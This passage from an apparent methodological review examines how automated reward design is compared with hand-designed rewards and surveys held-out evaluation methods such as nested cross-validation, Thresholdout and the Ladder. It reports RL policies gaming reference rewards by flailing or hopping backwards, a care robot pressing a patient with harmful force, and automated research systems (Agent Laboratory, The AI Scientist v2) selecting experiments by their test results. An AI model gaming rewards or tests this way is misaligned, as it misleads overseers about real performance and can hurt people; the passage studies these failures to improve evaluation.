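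Cardenoso and Caarls point out that someone who only needs a good policy can ignore the results on fresh seeds and take the peak result. That's reasonable, but then the hand-designed reward should also be judged by its peak result. The shipped Ant reward's scores had a standard deviation of 0.71 between seeds. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of 40 agents trained on that reward, with its constants unchanged, would be expected to reach about 8.6, which is between the two best LEARN-Opt results on the search seed. The standard deviation is estimated from only four runs, but it suggests that repeated training could account for much of LEARN-Opt's peak advantage.

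### Separate judges for the search and the result

When the same measure is used to select a reward and to report its performance, any error in the measure carries over into the reported result. Lee and colleagues partly avoid this in their system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA). OpenAI's GPT-5 splits an instruction into subtasks and scores each trained agent on every subtask from videos, and RDA selects the reward with the highest average score. For the published results, a different model, GPT-4.1, rated how well the videos followed the instruction, and the benchmark supplied a success rate. If a reward was selected because GPT-5 misread a video, that error raises the GPT-4.1 rating only if GPT-4.1 makes the same mistake. The two models may well share some mistakes, since both come from OpenAI.

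On 12 table-top tasks, RDA had an alignment rating of 0.95 and a success rate of 0.90, compared with 0.68 and 0.74 for the benchmark's dense rewards. On four simulated humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench, RDA's figures were 0.70 and 0.42, compared with 0.25 and 0.08 for the dense rewards. Eureka, using the same language model and computing budget, had a lower alignment rating than RDA on HumanoidBench (0.47) but a slightly higher success rate. Eureka searched without visual feedback, and in one task its robot threw a package to the target instead of pushing it.

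HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them from the official task definitions. One tells the robot to stand behind the package, keep contact and push. The alignment ratings are a harsh test of the benchmark's hand-designed rewards because the people who designed them had never seen these instructions. The success rates don't have this problem, and they still show a wide gap between the hand-designed and learned rewards.

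RDA can also start each training run from the best agent of the previous round, so its final agent may have had more training than one trained from scratch on the shipped reward. In a test on two tasks, adding this feature to Eureka raised the success rate only from 0.50 to 0.55, so it probably explains little of the difference in results. The number of candidates per round had a far larger effect. On the same two tasks, RDA's success rate was 0.20 with one candidate, 0.51 with two and 1.0 with eight. The number of candidates researchers allow could therefore determine whether RDA outperforms a hand-designed reward.

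*ROOT* goes further towards outside evaluation, though it includes no hand-designed rewards. During the search, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro describes videos of the agents, and the final choice is based on these descriptions. The published results include simulator measurements, ratings by a video model and choices by people, who took no part in the search. ROOT had the best or joint best model rating on six of seven tasks, but the best simulator measurement on only three. People preferred its agents in 51% to 63% of pairs. The most favourable results therefore came from the video model's ratings, the measure most similar to the one used in the search.

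The methods in that comparison trained each candidate for the same amount but tried different numbers of candidates. ROOT returns a stored policy without retraining it, and its published spread comes from three evaluation seeds. That spread doesn't include how much the results would vary if the search were repeated, so the results are better evidence about the chosen policies than about the rewards that produced them.

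### Equal budgets in BIRD

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* removes many of these inequalities, at least between automated methods. Its benchmark, BIRD, represents each method as a set of choices within one loop of writing, training, judging and revising, and methods that share a choice also share the code for it. The researchers, who work at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, ran six published methods on 21 simulated-robot tasks. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight candidates. The sixth, CARD, writes one reward per round and trained only four policies per search. On a given benchmark, all methods used the same learning algorithm, hyperparameters and number of steps per training run. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward.

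Giving the methods equal budgets required changing them. Eureka and two others normally generate sixteen candidates per round but were limited to eight. RF-Agent was cut from eleven rounds to five, while RDA was raised from four candidates per round to eight. A method tuned for a larger budget may look worse here than in its own paper, just as a reward tuned for one discount factor can fail at another.

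REvolve, which evolves several separate populations of rewards, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA did better on HumanoidBench. No other method consistently beat another by more than the uncertainty in the results, and most of the 95% intervals overlapped. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks and found that only four clearly helped. With 30 intervals at the 95% level, about one would be above zero by chance even if no choice had any effect. Some of the advantages reported in the original papers may therefore have depended on their particular tasks, code and feedback.

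It is unclear whether the scores come from fresh seeds. An appendix table lists the reward that each search "hands to the final retrain", but the appendices don't specify how many runs this retraining involved, which seeds it used, or whether it produced the published scores. The per-task graphs show the score of the policy that each search would return. The appendix on compute lists 40 trainings per search, and the five rounds of eight account for all of them, leaving none for a retrain. The published scores therefore probably come from agents trained during the search.

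If so, they measure policies fairly well but may overstate how good the rewards are. The effect would differ between methods. On the ten tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, four methods pick their winner by success rate, which is also the published score. RDA picks by video, so its winners have probably gained less from lucky training runs. CARD doesn't rank its rewards and returns the last one. With about a tenth of the training, it did worse than the others, though by less than the researchers expected. Selection bias in the other methods' scores could explain part of that gap.

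### A recipe tuned on four tasks

The BIRD researchers also developed a new method, ERA-U, by trial and error. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and stopped when one had a success rate 0.21 higher than RDA's (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32). ERA-U's searches never use the benchmark score, but the researchers used it to choose among the configurations. They were therefore tuning the settings of a search method against observed performance, much as others tune reward constants.

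Judging from the width of the published intervals, the best of 24 configurations would appear to lead RDA by about 0.12 even if all were equally good. The actual lead is larger, so it is probably not all luck. Its cause is hard to identify because the final step simultaneously added a new way of choosing the checkpoint, switched off early stopping and raised the budget from roughly 25 trainings to 40. A similar configuration without these changes had led RDA by only 0.01.

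The researchers then tested ERA-U on all 21 tasks. It came second overall, behind ERA-S, a version that differs in one setting and picks its winners by the reference reward, or by success rate on Meta-World. Both kept their ranks when the researchers left out the four tuning tasks, and when they left out all seven tasks they list as used during development. This makes overfitting to the four tuning tasks an unlikely explanation for the ranking. Few papers on reward design report such a check.

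However, the remaining tasks are not fully independent of development, because the study of 30 design choices influenced the recipe and four of the study's nine tasks (opening and closing a window, Hopper and Reacher) stayed in the supposedly unused set. That leaves ten tasks with no known role in development. Also, the published methods had already come close to the maximum score on every Meta-World task except the four used for tuning, so without those four, the Meta-World results are largely near-ties. The ranking is based on wins and losses between pairs of searches, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one.

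### High rewards and strange gaits

A good benchmark score may not mean good behaviour. Two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 clips without knowing which method had produced them, judging whether the robot had done the task and, in most cases, whether it had done it naturally. Their ratings of task completion had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's measure on Meta-World, but only 0.36 on Assistax, a set of care tasks, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench.

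On HumanoidBench, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward's target, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed instead of walking or crawling. To check that training wasn't the cause, the researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable reward. In an Assistax task, a robot scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

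The sample is small and both raters had co-written the paper, but few people would consider hopping backwards good walking. The result matters for any comparison that scores a learned reward by a hand-designed one. On these two tasks, a learned reward that taught a robot to walk properly might score lower than one that taught it to flail. Similarity to the hand-designed reward, measured by EPIC distance, is not a useful substitute either, because it had almost no correlation with the benchmark score on Meta-World or the MuJoCo locomotion tasks.

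Replacing the score with ratings from a model that watches videos introduces other errors. Claude Opus 5's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as the human ratings for poor and middling policies. For good policies, the average difference nearly doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Selecting policies by such ratings may therefore make it hard to tell a good policy from a very good one, and the final choice is usually between policies like these.

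BIRD also doesn't compare machine-written rewards with hand-designed ones under equal conditions. It withholds the reference rewards from the language model and uses them to rank candidates on the tasks outside Meta-World, but it doesn't include an agent trained on them in the comparison. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* states that machine-written rewards typically far surpass human ones, but it bases this on earlier papers such as Eureka, which didn't give human designers a matching budget. Adding a human designer as another method would take fairly little time on the smaller tasks. A Meta-World search took about five hours of computing on average, so a person could complete the same 40 training runs in a day or two.

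## Held-out evaluation in statistics and supervised learning

The BIRD researchers tested their new method on tasks they hadn't used to develop it, following an old rule that data used in choosing a method can't also be used to measure it fairly. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have developed ways to apply this rule and measured what happens when people break it.

### Training, validation and test data

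Developers of a supervised learning program usually split their labelled examples into three parts. They fit the program to the *training* data, then compare versions and hyperparameter settings on the *validation* data and keep the best. Finally, they score that version once on the *test* data, which nobody has used for anything else.

In reward design, the seeds and environments on which a designer observes her trained agents are validation data, because she changes the reward constants based on what she sees. Test data would be seeds and environments from which she has seen no results. Only two of the six published comparisons in the earlier table clearly had such a test.

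Setting data aside leaves less for training, which is a problem when there are few examples. *Cross-validation* reduces this problem by dividing the data into, say, ten parts called folds. The program trains on nine folds and predicts the remaining one, repeating this until it has predicted each fold once. The average error is a good estimate for a method that was fixed in advance. If someone instead tries twenty hyperparameter settings and reports the lowest average error, that estimate is too low.

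### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation repairs the estimate by treating the choice of settings as part of the training. It has an inner loop that tunes and an outer loop that scores:

1. Set aside one outer fold.
2. On the remaining data, run ordinary cross-validation for every candidate setting and choose the one with the lowest error.
3. Train a model with that setting on all of the remaining data.
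4. Score the model on the fold set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat for every outer fold and average the scores.

The average estimates how well the whole tuning procedure works on unseen data, not how well any single setting works, because different outer folds may lead to different settings. To get a model for use, the developer runs the tuning procedure once more on all the data. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that nested cross-validation is the same method the statistician Stone had earlier called "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

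With five environments, a reward designer could tune on four, have someone score the result on the fifth, and repeat this until each environment has been held out once. If she tries forty rewards per round, she will try two hundred. Each round needs a new designer because a person, unlike a search program, can't start with no memory of the earlier rounds.

### How large the bias can be

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias on random data. Each artificial data set had 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, with 6,000 random numbers per sample to imitate gene measurements. The numbers were unrelated to the classes, so every classifier's true error was 50%. Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 such data sets, tuned a classifier on each by cross-validation, and recorded the lowest error estimate. They also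 tested nested cross-validation on both the random data and data in which ten of the 6,000 measurements differed between the classes.

| Classifier and data | Error estimate that won the tuning | Nested estimate | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids, random data | 37.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine, random data | 41.7% | not reported | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine, ten useful measurements | not reported | 35.3% | 32.0% |

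Tuning only the amount of shrinkage made the first classifier look 12 points better than guessing. In more than a fifth of the random data sets, the lowest error estimate was over 20 points too low, which a researcher with only one data set could not have noticed.

The nested estimates err slightly in the other direction. Varma and Simon attribute this to the smaller training sets, which have 39 samples instead of 40. That may be right for the data with useful measurements, but an extra sample can't help on the random data, where there is nothing to learn. A more likely cause there is that removing one sample leaves its class one short, which biases the classifier towards the other class.

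However, the bias may be negligible if a researcher compares only a few stable models, according to *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a paper on predicting the properties of chemicals from their structure. A designer who compares two finished reward functions, using many random seeds for each, is in roughly that position.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned the two hyperparameters of one classifier on thirteen standard data sets, most of them real. They compared tuning once on all the data, before cross-validation, with tuning again within each fold. Tuning beforehand gave a lower error on all thirteen data sets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and on eleven of them the difference was more than twice its standard error.

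Whether a bias matters depends on the size of the differences a comparison is meant to detect. The difference of 1.19 points on a breast cancer data set was much smaller than the 12 points on random data, but three competing classifiers, tuned equally, were only 0.22 points apart on the same breast cancer data.

Cawley and Talbot also showed that tuning more hyperparameters can make test performance worse. They replaced a single scale setting with a separate one for each input. Setting all the scales equal gives the original model, so the larger model's best possible performance is at least as good. After tuning, the larger model was significantly better on only one of the thirteen data sets and worse on most. On a heart disease data set, it improved the measure used for tuning, but its test error was 22.8% instead of 16.7%. Extra reward constants could have the same effect, since each gives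 the designer another way to fit the peculiarities of a few training runs.

### Tuning one side better than the other

In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot compared three classifiers on the same thirteen data sets, each split into training and test examples in 100 ways (20 for the two largest). When they tuned all three separately on every split, the classifiers were nearly tied, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08.

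They then tuned only the first classifier, using a shortcut that was common at the time. They found its best settings on the first five divisions, took the median of each setting and used those medians on all the divisions. Its average rank improved to 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the others, a statistically significant difference where there had been an overall tie. The unequal tuning also raised the number of data sets on which it had the lowest error from five to eleven, out of thirteen.

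Reusing examples may partly explain this, since those used for tuning in one division could be test examples in another. To check, Cawley and Talbot repeated the procedure with artificial data in which no example appeared twice. The shortcut still gave lower errors, because a median of five tuned values is less noisy than any one of them. The classifier did perform better with those settings, but the comparison was unfair because the competing classifiers didn't have the same advantage.

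The shortcut also gave the largest advantage where the tuning was worst. When Cawley and Talbot deliberately made the first classifier's tuning noisy, the classifier ranked poorly in the equal comparison, but the shortcut hid this. They conclude that researchers should compare combinations of a learning algorithm and a tuning procedure, since neither can be judged alone. The same reasoning supports comparing whole reward-design procedures instead of finished rewards.

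### How a test set wears out

Nested cross-validation assumes that the tuning procedure was fixed before anyone saw the outer scores. In practice, a researcher may see a disappointing outer score, change the procedure and run it again. She is then using the outer folds to tune the procedure, and they gradually become validation data.

Using earlier scores to build new candidates can inflate the final score more than choosing the best of the same number of fixed candidates. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, illustrate this with an attack on the public rankings of machine learning competitions. Suppose a competition hides 1,000 yes-or-no labels and reports the accuracy of every submission. A contestant submits 500 lists of random guesses, the best of which should score about 55%. She then submits the majority vote of the 250 or so lists that scored above 50%. By the normal approximation,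 this vote scores about 65%, but it would be right only half the time on new labels.

Each list that scored above 50% agrees with the hidden labels slightly too often, and the majority vote adds up these small excesses. Four times as many lists would roughly double the vote's false advantage but barely raise the best single score. Designers don't tune rewards this way on purpose, but one who takes the collision penalty from one lucky run and the speed weight from another is also combining results from the same test.

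### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to keep using the same test data in *The Reusable Holdout*. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data. It has a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and it answers questions about averages, such as a classifier's accuracy:

1. Add random noise to T to get a working threshold.
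2. For each question, calculate the answer on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. If the two answers differ by less than the working threshold, with a little more noise added, return the training answer.
4. Otherwise, return the held-out answer plus noise of scale σ, draw a new working threshold and reduce B by one.
5. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

As long as the analyst's findings hold up on the held-out data, she gets back numbers she could have calculated herself, so she learns almost nothing about that data. She uses up the budget B only when the algorithm detects overfitting, and the noise then hides the details she would need to exploit the answer. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a companion paper, proves that the answers stay close to the truth with high probability however the analyst chooses her questions. The amount of held-out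 data required grows only logarithmically with the number of questions, but much faster with B.

Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on noise. The training and held-out sets each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes and random labels. An analyst looked for attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a magnitude of at least 0.01 in each. About 500 attributes met both conditions by chance. She then built a classifier that adds up these attributes, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation.

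With an ordinary held-out set, this classifier appeared to be 63% accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The 63% follows from how the attributes were selected. Those that pass the check have an average correlation of about 0.015 with the held-out labels, so their sum is shifted toward the correct label by an average of 500 × 0.015 ≈ 7.6, with a standard deviation of √500 ≈ 22, which is enough to get 63% of the labels right. When the analyst could consult the held-out data only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

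### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's simpler remedy for competitions, the Ladder algorithm, stores the best score reported so far. If a new submission beats that score by at least a set margin, the algorithm reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it reports the old score again.

This defeats the random-guessing attack. With a margin of two points, the 500 lists would produce only a few announcements, and the contestant couldn't tell which of the other lists had scored above 50%. Blum and Hardt prove that the announced score stays close to the true score of the best submission, and that the error grows only slowly with the number of submissions. The guarantee doesn't cover the scores of individual submissions, because the algorithm never reveals most of them.

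A colleague could run a Ladder for a reward designer by keeping a set of environments hidden from her and telling her only when a new reward has clearly beaten her best. She could still watch her agents fail in the tuning environments and revise the reward's constants. But she would learn little about faults that appear only in the hidden environments, which may be the ones she most needs to see.

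### Test sets that survived heavy use

Two large studies suggest that repeated use of test data does less harm in practice than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original instructions as closely as they could to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had been using for about a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

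The rankings suggest that those drops didn't come from years of overfitting. If researchers had tuned their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, the order of the models hardly changed, and an improvement of one point on the old test set went with an improvement of more than one point on the new one. Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. A fall in score on new data therefore doesn't prove that anyone overfitted. Booth and colleagues' definition allows for this by comparing a reward with an alternative.

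Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants see their scores on a public part of the test data throughout a competition, while a private part, scored once, decides the final ranking. In most competitions the two scores agreed closely, and the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The exceptions tended to be competitions with small test sets, or with public and private parts that came from different sources.

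These results are good evidence that ordinary researchers don't behave like the attacker with 500 random lists. They also mean a long history of tuning on a benchmark isn't enough by itself to dismiss a hand-designed reward.

### Why reward tuning may have less protection

The most obvious difference is noise. The ImageNet test set that most researchers use has 50,000 images, so a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. In the earlier worked example, a reward scored with five seeds has a standard error of 9 points. If the image models' true accuracies vary by about 3 points, noise accounts for under 1% of the variation in their scores, compared with 44% in the worked example.

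Image models also tend to misclassify the same pictures, so the difference between two models' scores is less noisy than either score. Two agents trained on different rewards may have very little random variation in common, even with the same seed, because their behaviour diverges as soon as they start to learn. A designer who watches a video of her agent also learns much more about one particular environment than a contestant learns from a single score.

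The formal remedies don't transfer easily either. Thresholdout needs many independent held-out examples. With only ten held-out environments, the training and held-out estimates would often differ by chance by more than any useful threshold, and noise strong enough to prevent overfitting to those environments would hide the differences between reward functions.

A test that uses fresh seeds each time stays valid however often the designer repeats it, and it takes only computing time. Environments are harder to replace if somebody has to build each one.

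Rankings of reward functions may also be less stable than rankings of image models. Recht and colleagues tested the same trained models on new images, whereas testing a reward function in a new learning context requires retraining, which changes the agent. Booth and colleagues did this and found that some rankings reversed.

### Fresh questions and stricter rules

Hu and Tang's loops, in which language models rewrite their own instructions, use tests about as small as those in reward tuning. They normally reused the same selection questions in every round. In one exploratory setting, Hu and Tang drew 64 new questions each round, which should stop a lucky score from carrying over to the next.

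Accuracy on held-out questions rose less with fresh questions (14.4 points) than with reused ones (21.3 points). Over three runs, the loops with fresh questions accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 for the loops with reused questions, and a larger share of them were harmful (39% against 25%, which could be chance). When questions are reused, a change that scored well by luck has an inflated score that later changes struggle to beat. This may have helped here because most proposed changes were bad. The evidence is weak because each version had only three runs and the two versions also differed in how many valid proposals they produced.

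Hu and Tang also tested stricter rules for accepting a change. In single decisions with 16 fresh questions, accepting any change that scored higher lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points on average. Requiring a larger gain, based on how often changes had helped in a pilot run, avoided this loss. But in complete runs with reused questions, this rule ended 2.1 points below accepting any higher-scoring change (p = 0.06). A rule that picked the best version on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A designer who requires a significant improvement before changing a constant may likewise reject too many good changes.

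Increasing the number of selection questions helped more reliably. On a question-sorting task, the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 questions to 24.2 with 256, but there was no clear increase on school mathematics problems.

Hu and Tang recommend measuring progress with a small audit that scores only the starting and final instructions on 64 questions the loop has never used. In loops with 16 selection questions, this removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The audit required 128 extra answers, a tenth of what the loop had already used. An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as the average true gain in those runs (6.2), so an unbiased test can be too small to show reliably whether the instructions improved.

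The audit matters most when a loop starts from something that already works well. When Hu and Tang started the loop from a competent instruction for the question-sorting task and used 16 questions, the average reported gain was 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 questions, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the held-out gain was 4.6. Refining a benchmark's reference reward is similar, because few changes will improve a reward that already works.

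### Programs that choose by test score

Automated research systems may break the rule without anyone intending it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied two programs that plan experiments, run them and write papers about the results. Each has a component that chooses the most promising of several finished experiments.

Luo and colleagues took 20 projects, each with five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and left everything else unchanged. A component that ignored test results would make the same choices as before. Each condition had 200 trials, ten per project.

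| System | Chose the best on training and validation: original, reversed | Chose the worst: original, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5%, 43.5% | 1%, 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82%, 31.5% | 0%, 49% |

Both systems clearly used the test results. Some of the shift may be reasonable caution, since excellent validation results followed by a terrible test result often indicate a mistake in the code. Caution can't explain why The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst validation results almost half the time. The study didn't measure how much choosing by test score would inflate the published results.

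This kind of selection is hard to detect from a finished paper. Luo and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 200 projects had reported only their best test results, as half of them had. Given only the paper, the model correctly flagged 32% of those projects and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. When it also had the code and the logs of every experiment, it correctly flagged 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. The projects came from only two systems, and their logs were complete, whereas people who tune a reward by hand seldom have complete logs.

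### Scores as a function of budget

A held-out test gives a fair score for the selected candidate, but the score still depends on how many candidates it was chosen from. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Show Your Work* that researchers report the expected best validation score for every tuning budget instead of a single best score.

Suppose a developer has tried n settings at random and sorted their scores from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, vₙ. The best of B random draws from this list is at or below the i-th score with probability (i/n)ᴮ. The expected best score is therefore

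E(B) = sum over i of vᵢ × [(i/n)ᴮ − ((i − 1)/n)ᴮ]

The developer can calculate this without more training runs, because the formula reuses the scores she already has. In an example with two models that classify the sentiment of sentences, a simple model had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten settings, and a neural network had the higher expected score for larger budgets. A single comparison at a large budget would have shown only that the neural network scored higher.

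The curve describes validation scores, so it includes the selection bias. If each candidate also has a held-out score, applying the same weights to those scores shows how well the chosen candidate really performs. Suppose five rewards have validation scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and corresponding held-out scores of 0.45, 0.40, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.60.

| Budget B | Expected best validation score | Expected held-out score of the reward chosen |
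|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The held-out scores must stay hidden until the tuning is over, or they become validation scores too. The formula assumes sampling with replacement, so it gives 0.73 for a budget of five even though the best of these five rewards scored 0.80. It works better for budgets well below the number of candidates tried.

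The formula suits hand tuning poorly, because a designer's fourth reward depends on what she saw with her third, and shuffling her attempts would destroy that order. A valid curve for hand design would average the held-out score of each designer's current best reward across several designers, after one attempt, two attempts and so on. Logs like those Booth and colleagues kept would make this possible, although with about four rewards per person the curve would be short.

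The unit in which a budget is measured also matters. Hu and Tang gave GEPA, the program for improving prompts, 1,000 evaluations in total. This allowed roughly 40 rounds of rewriting with 16 validation questions, but only three to five with 256. The true gain on the question-sorting task was about 19 points in both cases. A reward designer faces the same trade-off between trying more rewards and training more seeds for each one, and two sides with the same number of training runs may have divided them very differently.

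## Held-out seeds, environments and algorithms in reinforcement learning

A reward designer with a simulator can get new test data by changing the seed. This protects against what Whiteson and colleagues call data overfitting, where a result depends on particular random events. But as the worked example showed, new seeds don't remove a reward's fit to the environment she tuned it in. A held-out test therefore also has to change something she couldn't explore in advance, such as the environment or the learning algorithm.

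### Open, secret and meta-generalised tests

Whiteson and colleagues propose replacing the single test environment with a *generalised environment*, G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of drawing each one. In one example from a reinforcement learning competition, an agent must hover a helicopter in an unknown wind that differs from trial to trial.

In the *open* method, the designer knows G and may draw as many tuning environments from it as she likes. The evaluator then draws new ones for the test. To test a reward function this way, the evaluator would train new agents in each test environment, keeping the reward constants fixed. The designer can't tune to the test environments because nobody knows beforehand which ones will be drawn. She can tune to G as a whole, but that isn't overfitting if G is the range she means the reward for. In Hungry Thirsty,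 G could give equal probability to the twelve placements of food and water. The designer could study all twelve, but her reward would also have to work when food and water are in opposite corners, where 16 of the 30 rewards in Booth and colleagues' study failed.

The open method is only as good as G, which is somebody's guess about the real range. A designer may exploit features of G that real warehouses don't share, which Whiteson and colleagues call *uncertainty overfitting*. Their *secret* method prevents this by hiding G. The designer gets a fixed set of tuning environments, and a neutral third party tests her entry on others from the same source. The organisers can collect these environments without writing G down. But the test environments have to stay secret, which is feasible in a competition that judges all entries at about the same time, but probably not when comparing methods published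 years apart.

The *meta-generalised* method avoids secrecy by making the distribution itself random. The evaluator draws a generalised environment, then draws a series of environments from it, and repeats this many times. For example, most warehouses might have narrow aisles in one round and wide aisles in the next.

| Method | What the designer can see | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
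| Open | The distribution and any number of draws | Fit to particular seeds or environments | Someone must specify a realistic distribution |
| Secret | A fixed set of tuning environments | Also fit to a wrongly guessed distribution | A trusted tester, and usually a single contest |
| Meta-generalised | A distribution over distributions | The same as the secret method | Many more trials |

The third method adds little for a finished reward function, since a reward that can't adapt gets the same average score if the evaluator pools all the warehouses. It makes more sense for comparing design procedures. In each round, both sides would receive a few environments from the new distribution and produce a reward, which would then be tested on others. As in nested cross-validation, which this resembles, the hand-designed side would need a new person every round.

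### The tile-coding experiment

Whiteson and colleagues tried the open method on tile coding, which divides the range of each measurement into cells so that the agent can store a number for each cell. Someone normally has to specify the range first, and if it is much too wide, most cells go unused. The researchers compared an adaptive version, which spreads its cells over the values seen so far, with two fixed versions. One used a range wide enough for every possible environment. The other, which they called the cheater, was given the exact range for each environment.

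The environments were random variants of three standard problems, with added noise and distorted measurements. For each version, the researchers tried 3,024 combinations of settings, running each combination once in each of 25 tuning environments. They then ran the best combination in 100 new environments. The adaptive version did significantly better than the wide-range version on all three problems, and roughly as well as the cheater.

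In a single environment, the adaptive version would have had no advantage, because a designer can find the right range by trial and error. Nor can a test in one environment show the strength of a reward that is robust across environments but not the best in any of them. Whiteson and colleagues admit that they chose the distribution to favour the adaptive version, much as the lava maps favoured inverse reward design. They report only the test scores, so the experiment doesn't measure how much choosing among 3,024 candidates inflated the tuning scores, although all three versions had the same number of attempts.

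When scores are averaged across environments, one where distances run into the thousands will outweigh one where they stay below ten. Whiteson and colleagues suggest also counting how often one method beats the other in the same environment. When they mixed all three problems, the adaptive agent with the best average was significantly worse than another by this count. Averaging is safer for success rates because they share a scale, and counting wins would ignore the size of each difference.

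### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Papers rarely state which seeds were used for tuning. Eimer and colleagues measured what can go wrong when tuning hyperparameters, rather than reward constants. In one experiment, they tuned PPO on Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum has to swing its tip above a line. The score is roughly the number of steps this takes, up to 500, so lower is better.

The table compares two tuning programs. Random search tries settings at random, while DEHB gives many settings a short training run and continues only with the most promising. The researchers then trained agents with each program's best setting on new seeds (ten according to their table, five according to their text).

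| Number of tuning seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

DEHB scores slightly better than random search on the tuning seeds in three of the four rows, but far worse on new seeds in all four. Choosing between them by tuning score would therefore have selected the worse one in those three rows.

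Lucky seeds can hardly explain the whole gap, though. If a setting either solves Acrobot in about 80 steps or fails and uses all 500, an average of 465 means it fails on more than 90% of seeds. The chance of it succeeding on all five tuning seeds is then about 4 in a million, yet DEHB's settings averaged 79 steps over five tuning seeds. Something else probably differed between tuning and testing, but the published description doesn't make clear what. Random search's smaller gaps are probably a better guide to how large a gap seeds alone can produce.

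Eimer and colleagues also report that using more than three tuning seeds generally worsened test performance, perhaps by making the search harder. This is weak evidence because the results varied widely. On a second task, random search with five tuning seeds had an average test score of 398, with a standard deviation of 486 between tuning runs.

Their larger experiment is more encouraging for automatic tuning. On six harder tasks, they compared hand-tuned settings with those found by automatic searches of 16 or 64 training runs, and tested the automatic ones on ten unseen seeds. The search method DEHB had a better average rank than the hand-tuned settings at both budgets, even though the developers of one hand-tuned baseline had used 810 runs. The tuning procedure for the other baseline had not been published, and those for reference rewards usually aren't either.

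Keeping the tuning seeds separate from the evaluation seeds takes very little effort. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a program to try 200 settings on seeds numbered from 100,000 upwards, so that none of those seeds recurs in the final evaluation. One example doesn't show that the practice is common.

### How many environments are enough?

New environments are a harder test than new seeds. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents in mazes containing objects to collect and objects to avoid. They used 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 training mazes at three levels of difficulty. The best agents reached the maximum training reward in every case, but their reward in new mazes depended heavily on how many mazes they had trained in. Agents trained in only ten did badly in new mazes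 at all three levels.

Zhang and colleagues then flipped the sign of each object's reward at random in the training mazes. When they flipped half the signs, nothing an agent learned in one maze could help in another, but agents with few training mazes still scored close to the maximum by memorising those mazes. Two common precautions, random starting positions and occasionally forcing the agent to repeat its last action, did not reliably prevent or even reveal the memorisation. If a designer's agent succeeds every time in the layouts she used for tuning, it may therefore have memorised them.

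In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) investigated how many training environments are needed to eliminate this problem. Their benchmark, Procgen, has 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new ones. In almost all the games, agents strongly overfitted to small training sets, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. Agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels became competent at the first several, but tests on a random sequence showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

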